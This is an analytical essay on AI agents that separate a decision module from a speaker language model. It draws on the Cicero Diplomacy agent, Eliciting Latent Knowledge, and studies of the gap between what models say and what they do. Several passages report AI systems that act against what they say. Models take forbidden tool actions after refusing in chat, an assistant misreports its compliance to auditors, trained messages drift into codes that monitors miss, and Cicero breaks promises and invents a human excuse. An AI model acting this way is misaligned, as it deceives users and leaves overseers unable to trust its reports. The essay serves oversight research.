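People with intact brains can make similar mistakes. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in about 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% even when the researchers counted suspicions that came up later. Otherwise they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers found no significant difference in emotion, specificity or certainty between these explanations and those for real choices.

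Later studies found the effect, called choice blindness, with jam, tea and political opinions, but how often people notice varies a lot. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, participants detected 80% of the swaps if an expert interviewer had helped them describe how they made their choice. So people may often have better access to their reasons than they use. The experiments also depend on deception, and it's reasonable to trust that the photograph in your hand is the one you picked. They show that people can explain a choice fluently without knowing its cause, but not that most everyday explanations are wrong.

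### Whether machines will divide the same way

The brain evidence shows that a general intelligence can have separable parts for reasoning and language, but not that engineers will build one that way. In MIT's news report *Separating logic and language*, Kean says only that the differences between brains and language models might offer useful insights for future models. Engineers can also borrow from the brain without copying this division. The six-part planner that Liu and colleagues describe is based on the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, but every part is a language model.

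Kean and colleagues stress that the brain's systems for language and thought also develop together and constantly exchange information. Connecting a finished language model to a separate planner provides neither the shared development nor the constant exchange. If the brain is a guide to design at all, it suggests giving the model and the planner a richer connection than a five-word message.

Training might separate language from thought without anyone designing it to. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for this separation in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about people. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The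 researchers compared a model's activity on the two problems to estimate how much each artificial neuron contributed to the answer, then kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

Two tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different areas. The researchers then disrupted the neurons important for one task by giving them the values they would have had on the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5 points on tasks in other areas. The split was sharpest for language, where disruption lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on non-language tasks. Models with disrupted language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly, while models with disrupted physical-reasoning neurons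 reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

Results from smaller models were less clear. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of internal connections, that could reproduce at least 85% of the model's performance. Circuits for different formal tasks had a median overlap of only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 between formal and functional tasks. If the models had a single language region, the overlap between formal tasks should have been much higher. But a circuit from one formal task did somewhat better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, so there was some division in what the circuits could do. The findings could differ because of the size of the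 models or the methods used.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, instead found signs that social reasoning and language understanding overlap in language models. Across 48 models, those that were better at reasoning about other people's beliefs and desires were also better at understanding what a speaker implies (a correlation of 0.68), and tests of the models' internal workings gave suggestive evidence of common mechanisms. This fits with Han and colleagues' results, because working out what someone means is partly social reasoning. The overlap also makes it unlikely that a speaker model could consist of the language part alone, since explaining a decision to a person requires an idea of what that person already believes.

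The separation that Han and colleagues found differs from the modular assumption because the language and reasoning neurons mostly sit in the same layers of one network and were trained together. If training already produces this much specialization, developers have less reason to build a separate planner to keep reasoning apart from language. Without a separate planner, though, they would have no interface message to read.

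## Safety arguments: what changes when the speaker is not the decider

A divided agent gives people an interface message to read, but it also puts the speaker model between them and the decision module. Testers learn much of what they know about a language model's safety by talking to it. They ask for help with something harmful and note whether it refuses. With a divided agent such as Cicero, this tests the speaker model and may reveal little about the decision module.

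### What good manners are evidence of

Suppose the delivery company's decision module has learned that driving time falls when customers in outlying villages stop using the company, so it delays their parcels. The interface message is still "parcel 14, two days late", and the speaker model still writes a courteous letter of apology. An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. The letter is equally likely whether the module is delaying parcels to save one trip or to make a village's customers leave, so even a thousand such letters wouldn't show which.

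Words and actions can conflict even when one model produces both. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five language models matched requests in plain chat and with tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. The models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When they had tools, they still took a forbidden action on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. The lowest figure is weak evidence of safety because it belongs to Command R 7B, which used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those uses was unsafe. Reminding the models about safety narrowed the gap between chat and tool use but didn't close it.

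These were open models of modest size, and the tool versions of the requests named the tools, so the wording wasn't identical. But *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same contradiction in six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one case, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document. Across the six models, this happened 219 times even when the instructions told them to check that each action was authorized. *Mind the GAP* judged refusals only by the final reply, so some may have been sincere in a limited way. A model could have opened the records, seen what they were and then declined to pass them on. But opening them was already forbidden, and someone reading only the reply would have missed it.

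An ordinary chatbot may also be divided between a speaker and a decider. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users then talk to the Assistant, and how much this tells them about the whole model is an open question. The view at one end of the range the paper describes is that an "outer agent" uses the Assistant as a puppet for its own ends. If so, a single network would contain both the speaker and a separate decider.

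There is also evidence that models' statements can be informative. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then tested how much of that belief a single question could recover. For the best models, one stated probability accounted for over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. Weak models did much worse. This is encouraging for agents in which one model both plans and talks, but an agent can report its beliefs accurately while pursuing a bad goal. If the speaker is a separate model, it can state the decision module's probability only if the interface message includes it.

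### How much fits through the interface

There is an information-theoretic limit on what the speaker model can reveal. Let S be the state of the decision module, including its chosen plan, M the interface message, and U the utterance people read. Mutual information, written I(S;U), measures in bits how far knowing U reduces uncertainty about S. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

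What M and U together tell about S can be added up in either order:

I(S;M) + I(S;U|M) = I(S;U) + I(S;M|U)

The term I(S;U|M) is the information about S that the words add for someone who has already read the message. If the decision module affects the words only through the message, this term is zero. The last term, I(S;M|U), can't be negative, so I(S;U) ≤ I(S;M), which is the data processing inequality.

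Suppose the decision module chooses among eight equally likely plans, so identifying one takes 3 bits. If the interface message to the speaker model is a single bit, such as 0 for "on time" and 1 for "late", the speaker's words can convey at most 1 bit about the plan. That leaves at least 2 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely plans, so a reader who guesses the plan from the words will be right at most one time in four. An honest speaker model can't raise this limit, even by writing longer letters, and a dishonest one can make the reader's guesses less accurate.

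The number of bits in a message doesn't measure its importance, however. If one of the eight plans is dangerous and the message only indicates whether the module chose it, the message carries about 0.54 bits on average. It leaves out almost 2.5 bits, but the reader still learns whether the chosen plan is dangerous, which matters most. Developers should therefore care more about what information the message contains than about how much.

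The simple bound also assumes that the speaker model has no other information related to the plan. But it may share some context, C, with the decision module, such as the weather forecast or the company's rules. The bound then becomes I(S;U) ≤ I(S;M,C), so the words can convey whatever the message and the context reveal together. Suppose four of the eight plans are for snow and four for dry roads, and the forecast determines which four are available. A speaker model given the forecast can rule out half the plans without any message. A one-bit message that halves the rest leaves two plans, or 1 bit of uncertainty. A reader who has also seen the forecast learns only the one bit in the message, and the relevant bound for that reader is I(S;U|C) ≤ I(S;M|C).

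Context can make a speaker model sound better informed about a particular decision than it is. The model infers from the forecast what the decision module normally does when it snows. If the module does something unusual, the inference will be wrong, and people overseeing an agent most need to hear about unusual decisions.

Follow-up questions can draw out more information than one small message carries. When Lera-Leri and colleagues connected a solver to GPT-4o, the solver ran a new search to answer each "why not?" question, so every answer brought new information through the interface. When follow-up questions are allowed, the bound applies to the whole exchange instead of to one message.

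Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, applies the inequality to auditors who see only an AI's text. For example, an auditor tells an assistant to open fifty files one at a time, and the assistant agrees but processes them all in a single batch. Shin concludes that nobody can detect this from the text alone. The inequality supports a weaker claim, that auditors can't extract more information about the assistant's behavior than the text contains. The text might still contain some. In Shin's tests it apparently contained little, since nine people who read only the text correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which the assistant had complied. The log of the assistant's tool calls showed which sessions these were.

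Other sources of information matter for the same reason. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a system in full control of one channel can hide only distinctions that every other channel misses, if the evaluator compares the channels and the system can't influence the others. Location records from the vans would show that one village's parcels are always late, whatever is written in the letters, but the records alone would not show why.

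A narrow interface is easier to monitor and protects the listener. If the messages are short and in plain text, a person or program can log and read all of them, which is impossible with the decision module's millions of internal numbers. With one bit per letter, the decision module also can't specify a persuasive conversation, so any persuasive detail has to come from the speaker model.

A log records what the module passed on, but not what it left out. The module's actions also don't go through this interface, so it could send only harmless messages while choosing harmful routes. Messages that carry more information can address the first problem, but they take longer to read and leave more room for manipulation.

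### Training the speaker on results

Developers would not have to design the interface message by hand if they trained the agent end to end, so that all the components learn together from the final result and the messages between them can change. Suppose the delivery company trains its agent this way and rewards it for keeping customers. If a letter says that volumes are unusually high, 2 in 100 customers leave, compared with 5 in 100 if it says that their village is expensive to reach and that a delay costs the company little. Training will make the first letter more common, whatever caused the delay. This can happen without anyone instructing the speaker model to mislead and without any change to the decision module's plans.

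Over millions of letters, this kind of training rewards general skills such as calming people down and talking them out of a refund. The speaker model would come to behave as if keeping customers were its own goal, and an inspector who examined only the decision module would miss this. This argument is based on how reward works, not on findings about existing two-part agents. Experiments would be needed to show how far the tendency would spread, for instance to letters unrelated to keeping a customer.

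Experiments have shown more directly that messages can lose their ordinary meaning. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela took agents that had already learned to produce natural language and rewarded them for success at a shared task. The agents' messages could quickly become very different from natural language. A simple game, like one in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021), helps explain why. One player sees whether a target is on the left or the right and writes "left" or "right" to the other, who then chooses a direction. If the first always writes the opposite of what it sees, and the second always goes the opposite way from the message, they win every time, so the reward gives them no reason to use the words in their usual sense.

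The same thing could happen between a decision module and a speaker model. After enough joint training, the message "parcel 14, two days late" might also signal to the speaker model that this customer rarely complains. Anyone reading the log would see an ordinary message and miss the added meaning, so end-to-end training weakens the main argument for a logged text interface.

Several remedies reduce the drift. Lee and colleagues got the best results when they also trained the agents to write probable English and to keep their messages tied to images. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) had a pretrained language model generate the sentences and used the reward only to choose among them. This keeps the English intact, but it wouldn't keep a report faithful. If the reward is for retaining customers, the highest-scoring of a hundred fluent letters may well be misleading.

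It therefore seems safer to train the speaker model separately and leave it unchanged. Its training never rewarded it for the company's schedules, so it has no stake in the plan. But that training may have given it other biases. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite evidence that models trained on human feedback adjust their answers to what they expect the user to think. A separately trained speaker model might therefore still give the customer a welcome explanation for the delay of parcel 14 instead of an accurate one. The company would also have a financial reason to end the separation, since a speaker model that keeps more customers is worth more.

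### A reporter that nobody can check

If developers remove the bottleneck and let the speaker model read everything inside the decision module, the speaker model can give a full report, but they still have to train it to do so. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is hard. The paper's problem, usually shortened to ELK, is how to train an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves.

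"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. One part, the predictor, uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. To predict that footage accurately, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The developers therefore add a reporter, which shares that computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

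People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers, say, that it is in a robber's bag. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The two differ only when the footage fools people, and those cases can't be in the training data. If the people who wrote the training answers made mistakes, the simulator would score higher than the translator, because it would copy the mistakes.

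Obvious fixes tend to fail when someone searches hard for counterexamples. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator might be expected to ignore that state. But a simulator could use the state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary as required and still reveal nothing about the diamond.

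*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem mathematically. It defines an answer as truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. In one example, an AI learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the AI may have learned either to detect faulty code or to predict what the engineer would say. These lead to different answers when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

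They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator and so be dishonest. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator. The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training can't guarantee an honest agent, but it doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong, and it applies only when the training method has no preference among equally capable agents. Christiano and colleagues likewise look for methods that work in the worst case, and they consider it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

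The proof covers feedback on what an agent does, so feedback on its internal states might avoid the problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies a pair of networks. One describes in words a list of numbers from inside the language model Qwen3-8B, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. The networks can be trained on how well the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so nobody has to know the right description. But because the two networks learn together, they could develop a private code, as the players of the left-right game could. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports another problem, which is that a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states can become blind to particular concepts.

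*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead varies the quality of oversight during training, aiming to get the deployed model to give answers an ideal evaluator would approve. No ideal evaluator is available during training, so success still depends on how the model generalizes, which is the original problem.

This matters little when the answer to a question soon becomes known. The customer will find out whether parcel 14 arrives, and the company can train its speaker model on thousands of such outcomes. It is harder to check the real reason for the delay, and harder still to check whether a general agent's ten-year plan is safe.

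### Agents whose plans are already in words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents avoid much of this trouble because anyone can read the file that holds their goals and plans. Developers can also state the goal in English instead of approximating it with a reward. In one experiment they describe, researchers wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick. It learned to flip the brick over instead. A language agent told to put the red brick on the blue one would not treat flipping it as success. The interface message can also be the whole plan, so the information bound is much less restrictive.

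Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate the benefit by starting from Joe Carlsmith's four probabilities: that safe general agents will be much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones (0.4), that some agents will then seek power (0.65), that this will permanently disempower humanity (0.4), and that the result will be an existential catastrophe (0.95). Their product is about 10%. They divide the first and third by ten and halve the second, which lowers the product to about 0.05%. Smaller reductions lower it to 1.9%.

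The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Both tenfold cuts depend on the sentences in the file actually guiding the agent. Readable goals make the agent easier to direct, and readable plans make misbehavior easier to catch. If the language model writes one plan and acts on other considerations, both benefits shrink, and so does most of the 200-fold reduction.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether the underlying language model might have goals of its own. They reply that it has no information that its outputs are driving an agent, that its weights don't change while the agent runs, and that it would have to store any long-term scheme in the memory file, where people could read it. They also don't give much weight to evidence that written reasoning can omit the real cause of an answer, partly because they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But Cartagena and Teixeira note that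 later tests found models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

The claim that the model lacks information about whether its outputs lead to actions has held up worst. Agents like those Gupta and colleagues tested have descriptions of their tools in the input text, which provide ample information that they do. A commenter on the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument also objected that training on human feedback over fairly long tasks already prepares a model to act as an agent, and that developers would train special versions for the purpose. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that a model trained to act on its own is a different design from the one they were defending.

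The commenter also asked why an agent's memory would have to be in readable English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that this is part of what defines a language agent. Their reply answers the objection to their definition but not to their forecast, because people would benefit from readable memory only if developers kept it even when an agent that stored its plans as numbers worked better.

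## Cicero: a planning engine with a language model as its voice

Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, is the best-documented agent with a separate decision module and speaker model. Its developers published the design, test results and code, and other researchers later checked how well its messages matched its moves. Its language model is very small by current standards, so its clumsier mistakes are weak evidence about a modern speaker model. The design is more informative, because some of the mismatches between Cicero's messages and its plans would remain with a much better language model.

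In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe before the First World War. On each turn they exchange private messages in pairs, then submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. Equal forces block each other, so players need others to support their moves, but agreements aren't binding. Everyone sees the orders afterward, so researchers can compare players' promises with their actions.

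### From the board to a message

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero turned a board position into a message. Cicero first used a model trained on human games to predict what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far. On its own, this model was easily misled by false messages. In one position, it gave a 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had never agreed to this, and the model gave Belgium an 85% probability. In human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement, and the model had learned that correlation.

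A planning algorithm called piKL corrected these predictions. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also plays much as a human would. A policy π gives a probability for each possible move, and player i's policy maximizes

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the expected score against the other players' policies π_−i, and τ_i is the imitation model's prediction for player i. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the policy departs from that prediction, and λ sets how heavily departures are penalized. The solution multiplies the predicted probability of each move by exp(Q/λ), where Q is the move's expected score, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the imitation model gives move A 90% and move B 10%, B's expected score is 0.06 higher, and λ is 0.03. B's odds then rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises to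 45%.

Cicero chose its own move by a similar rule. It took the move with the highest expected score plus λ log τ, where τ is the probability that a human who had held the same conversations would make that move. This term favored keeping agreements, but λ was only 0.003. If such a human would be 100 times as likely to keep an agreement as to break it, the term favored keeping it by 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. Cicero would therefore break the agreement for any expected gain above 0.014, on a scale where an outright win counts as 1 and the average player scores 0.143.

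The chosen move formed half of the "intent", Cicero's interface message. The other half was a move for the player Cicero was writing to. Cicero chose the move that would help it most from those the player seemed likely to make and a human might plausibly discuss. The intent clearly affected the wording. When Cicero played England, it asked France for support if the intent was to take Belgium, and offered support if the intent was to help France take Belgium.

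A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then wrote candidate messages. Meta had trained it further on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. Besides the intent, it received the state of the board, recent orders and all of Cicero's conversations.

To teach the dialogue model to follow intents, the developers had to label each human message with the moves it was about. They used a second model to predict the moves each message seemed to agree on. They didn't use the moves people actually made, because a player who promised support and then attacked would have taught the dialogue model to pair attack plans with friendly promises. From the second model's training data, they removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, judged by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was to follow. On a small test set, its labels included the moves in the message 97%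 of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

Finally, Cicero filtered the candidates. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and together rejected about 53% of messages in live games. A consistency filter rejected messages that would make a reader think Cicero's intended move less likely. In a test that included only 20 messages that contradicted their intent, it caught 65% of them. A value filter screened for strategic blunders, such as warning a player of an attack. It predicted how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidates and, if the differences were large enough, discarded the three that would leave Cicero worst off.

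Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. One player mentioned after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot.

### How well the words matched the plan

Two Diplomacy experts rated messages written for 126 situations. When the speaker model was given the intent, 92.86% of its messages matched the plan, compared with 83.33% for a version given the board but no intent and 76.19% for a plain language model given only the conversation. Adding the intent therefore reduced mismatches from 21 to 9.

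The experts had co-written the paper and chosen situations they found interesting, though they didn't know which version had written which message. The messages they rated hadn't been filtered, so the ones Cicero sent were probably somewhat better. The test was also fairly easy to pass, since even a model with no access to the plan wrote messages that matched it three times in four, probably because many Diplomacy messages are vague enough to fit almost any plan.

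A faithful report also has to give the real reasons for a move, but the intent contained only the moves. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the intent gave them little control over explanations. The speaker model was so bad at explanations that they trained a classifier to catch invented endings to phrases such as "I moved to the English Channel because".

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes an exchange from a game in which Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some safe gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. That explanation may have been true, since the planner did predict Russia's moves. But the intent didn't include that prediction, so the speaker model could have written the same sentence whatever the planner expected. The delivery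 company's speaker model was in the same position when the customer asked about parcel 14.

### Gaps that came with the design

Cicero recomputed its intent every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest one. A promise made in the first minute of a turn could be out of date by the fourth, and no component was designed to tell the other player. The program that decided when to write didn't take the intents as input. The developers added a rule that prompted a message if the first intent of the turn called for cooperation, but no similar rule prompted one when the plan changed later. For speed, Cicero also ran each conversation on a separate machine and computed its orders on another, so a message to England could fail to take into account what Germany had just written.

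The planner chose moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitated human intents supplied the moves for later turns. Bakhtin and colleagues did this to save time, and they argue that the best future moves matter less because the future board is so uncertain. That is reasonable for choosing moves, but players also make promises about next year. When Cicero made such promises, they reflected what a human might plan in that position rather than moves the planner had chosen.

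Cicero's messages were likely to be least informative when it planned to attack the recipient, which is when the recipient most needed to know its plans. People rarely announce an attack to its victim, so the speaker model had few examples of what to write in that situation. The value filter also tended to remove any message that revealed the attack.

No plan guided Cicero's small talk. During one game, its servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The intent contained only moves, so the speaker model most likely produced the excuse by imitating the people whose messages it had learned from. The developers knew about this weakness and had blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but no such list can cover everything people chat about.

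A modern language model would probably not claim to have a girlfriend if its instructions said it was an AI and should admit it. Meta wanted Cicero to pass as human, so it didn't tell players they had an AI opponent until the research was over. Fixing the outdated promises and the lack of planning for future turns requires a planner that looks further ahead and a rule that the agent must report changes of plan, not just better writing.

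### The dispute over deception

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, claimed that Cicero would never intentionally backstab. Park and colleagues examined the game records and called Cicero "an expert liar".

Park and colleagues' main example is a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal with Germany before making the promise to England.

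The developers had already addressed such cases in a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022. Andrew Goff, posting from the account MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero "only ever 'lied' by accident". According to Goff, the team could see that Cicero's messages matched its plan when it sent them and that the plan changed later. Space Daily reported that when AFP asked Meta about the findings of Park and colleagues, the company did not contest the claim about deception. Meta called Cicero purely a research project and said it had no plans to use it in products.

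The order of the messages is evidence against a simple change of plan, but Cicero's design makes premeditation unlikely too. The planner planned only the current turn's moves and didn't model how a message would affect a relationship later in the game, so it couldn't plan a false alliance to exploit afterward. An intent was a list of orders and couldn't express "if anyone invades", so the speaker model must have added at least that part of the promise. The speaker model had both conversations in its input and had learned from human players, who do reassure England while they plot with Germany. Quite possibly it imitated them, and the filters let the message through.

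If so, the planner chose an attack, the speaker model wrote what people write in that situation, and neither had planned to deceive England, though the effect on England was the same. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth, and they deliberately don't require the system to have intentions. Cicero's value filter fits this definition best, because it scored messages by their effect on the recipient's moves, not their accuracy. "Expert liar" still seems too strong for a system built this way, and a few striking transcripts can't show that the false beliefs were systematic.

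### Counting broken commitments

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, with ten-minute turns. Players knew there was a bot in the game. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each one they received as true or false. Cicero won 20 of the games.

To measure broken promises, the researchers adapted an idea from Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), whose *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy agents that negotiate through formal contracts instead of ordinary language. Let a be a move that one player tells another it will make, and A the set of orders it finally submits. Then

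BC(a, A) = 1 if a is not in A, and 0 otherwise.

If Germany agrees to move to Sweden and attacks Norway instead, BC is 1. Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as a commitment, and so does a promise the player sincerely meant but later abandoned. The formula therefore measures whether listeners could rely on what a player said, whatever the player intended. A parser, a program that translates sentences into a structured form, finds the promised moves.

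Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans (53 of 6,960). Humans did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other (35 of 2,276) and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. Yet humans thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans.

The detector made many mistakes. An expert checked 4,792 messages and found 28 lies. The detector flagged 20 of these and raised 19 false alarms. Its precision (the share of flags that were right) was 0.51, and its recall (the share of lies it found) was 0.71. A person would have to check its flags before anyone could rely on it as a monitor.

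These errors probably don't explain why Cicero's rate was lower. The detector wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest messages. If its error rates were the same for Cicero and humans, correcting for them would give about 0.5% for Cicero and 1.6% for humans, widening the gap. The detector also misses lies about alliances, which people often tell, because they name no particular move. However, counting lies per message favors a talkative player. Cicero sent about 205 messages per game for each power it played, and humans sent about 107. If a larger share of Cicero's messages were chatter, its rate per promise would compare less well with the human rate.

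The players' suspicions are weak evidence that Cicero was dishonest. Players were poor at spotting lies. They marked 45 of their own messages to each other as lies, but the recipients correctly identified only five. They also got better at telling which opponents were Cicero as a game went on, so they may have distrusted its messages because a bot wrote them or because they made little sense. Recognizing Cicero may also have made players less honest. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, about 5%, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other.

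Jonathan May, one of the researchers, judged Cicero's messages more harshly than these rates would suggest. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), May calls them "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". The rates and May's judgment can both be right, because a player can send many messages that contain no information about moves, and so neither break a commitment nor reveal a plan. About half of the 8,878 utterances from human games that the researchers annotated to build the parser were of this kind.

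### How much the talking mattered

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent full natural language, messages about game actions only, or random messages from old games. Copies that sent only messages about actions did best, but their advantage over copies that sent random messages was just 0.2 supply centers, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gave an advantage of 2.8. Replacing Cicero's messages with random ones therefore made almost no difference to the results.

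Bakhtin and colleagues had found something similar, with one important exception. In simulated games, a Cicero without intents or filters scored 14.5% against six ordinary copies, almost exactly an equal share. A version that neither sent messages nor used those it received scored 10.5%. Against six agents that only imitated humans, silence reduced Cicero's score from 32.0% to 13.7%, but removing the intents did not lower it. The imitators had learned that friendly players write a lot, so they cooperated with anyone who sent many messages, whatever the content.

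People are harder to satisfy than artificial partners, and Cicero's conversations with them did affect its moves. In the league games, its final orders included 2.6 support moves per game coordinated with other players, compared with about 2.1 in the orders it would have given before any talk. Human players averaged 3.5. But the simulations should concern developers who train such an agent end to end against artificial partners, because the score alone would not have kept the messages tied to the plan.

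### Beyond one board game

Cicero shows that a planner can use a separate language model to negotiate skillfully with people, and that a structured interface message makes the words match the plan more often. It is weaker evidence that this design would suit a general agent. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis pointed out in Communications of the ACM in 2022 that specialists had built Cicero by hand for the fast version of one game, and that even a new map would probably require retraining it almost from scratch.

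The interface depended on Diplomacy's compact notation for legal orders, which meant that intents could specify a turn's whole plan in a few lines. A general agent that runs a company has no such notation. The game also reveals every player's orders within minutes, so broken commitments are easy to count. And its players expect some deception, so breaking fewer promises than they do is a low standard for an assistant that people have to trust.

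Later Diplomacy agents mostly drop the separate planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any general language model play the full game, with one model writing both the messages and the orders. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to analyze 1,864 messages from language models playing the game and found that over 98% matched the sender's stated objectives. This is a weaker test than comparing messages with orders, because the objectives are also only statements. Allowing negotiation considerably lowered the scores of OpenAI's o1, a strong planner, so combining good planning with fluent language wasn't enough to make a model a good negotiator.

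*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses the part of Cicero's planner that estimates the value of a position to flag other players' proposals that are likely to be deceptive. Other researchers are studying how messages change when language models learn Diplomacy through reinforcement learning. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hypotheses to test, including that agents will increasingly offer explicit exchanges of favors and unite others against a common enemy.

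Using a single model doesn't remove the interface message. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the model doesn't see the full negotiations when it writes its orders. It first has to summarize them, including which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them. A monitor could compare this statement, which Cicero never produced, with both the promises and the orders. But if the summary leaves out a promise, the model may break that promise simply because it is no longer in the input.

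## Voice assistants and robots that divide talking from deciding

Diplomacy researchers have mostly dropped the separate planner, but makers of voice assistants have been adding one to keep replies fast. People in conversation reply to each other within a fraction of a second, while a language model that reasons before it answers can take a minute or more.

### Why talking and thinking came apart

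*LTS-VoiceAgent* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict between speed and accuracy by having a language model answer spoken questions either at once or after reasoning. On mathematics word problems, immediate answers took 0.9 seconds and were right 75.5% of the time. Reasoning raised accuracy to 84.0% but increased the delay to 37 seconds. On a set of competition mathematics and graduate science questions, reasoning raised accuracy from 4.4% to 18.5%, but the delay reached two and a half minutes, longer than most callers would wait in silence. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists this conflict as one of the three main obstacles in audio reasoning.

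DeepMind's Talker-Reasoner, the design behind the 2024 sleep coach, was an early way to divide talking from deciding. Christakopoulou and colleagues named its halves after Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The Reasoner writes notes in a fixed format that includes the phase the coaching has reached. The Talker waits for the Reasoner only when the notes show the planning phase.

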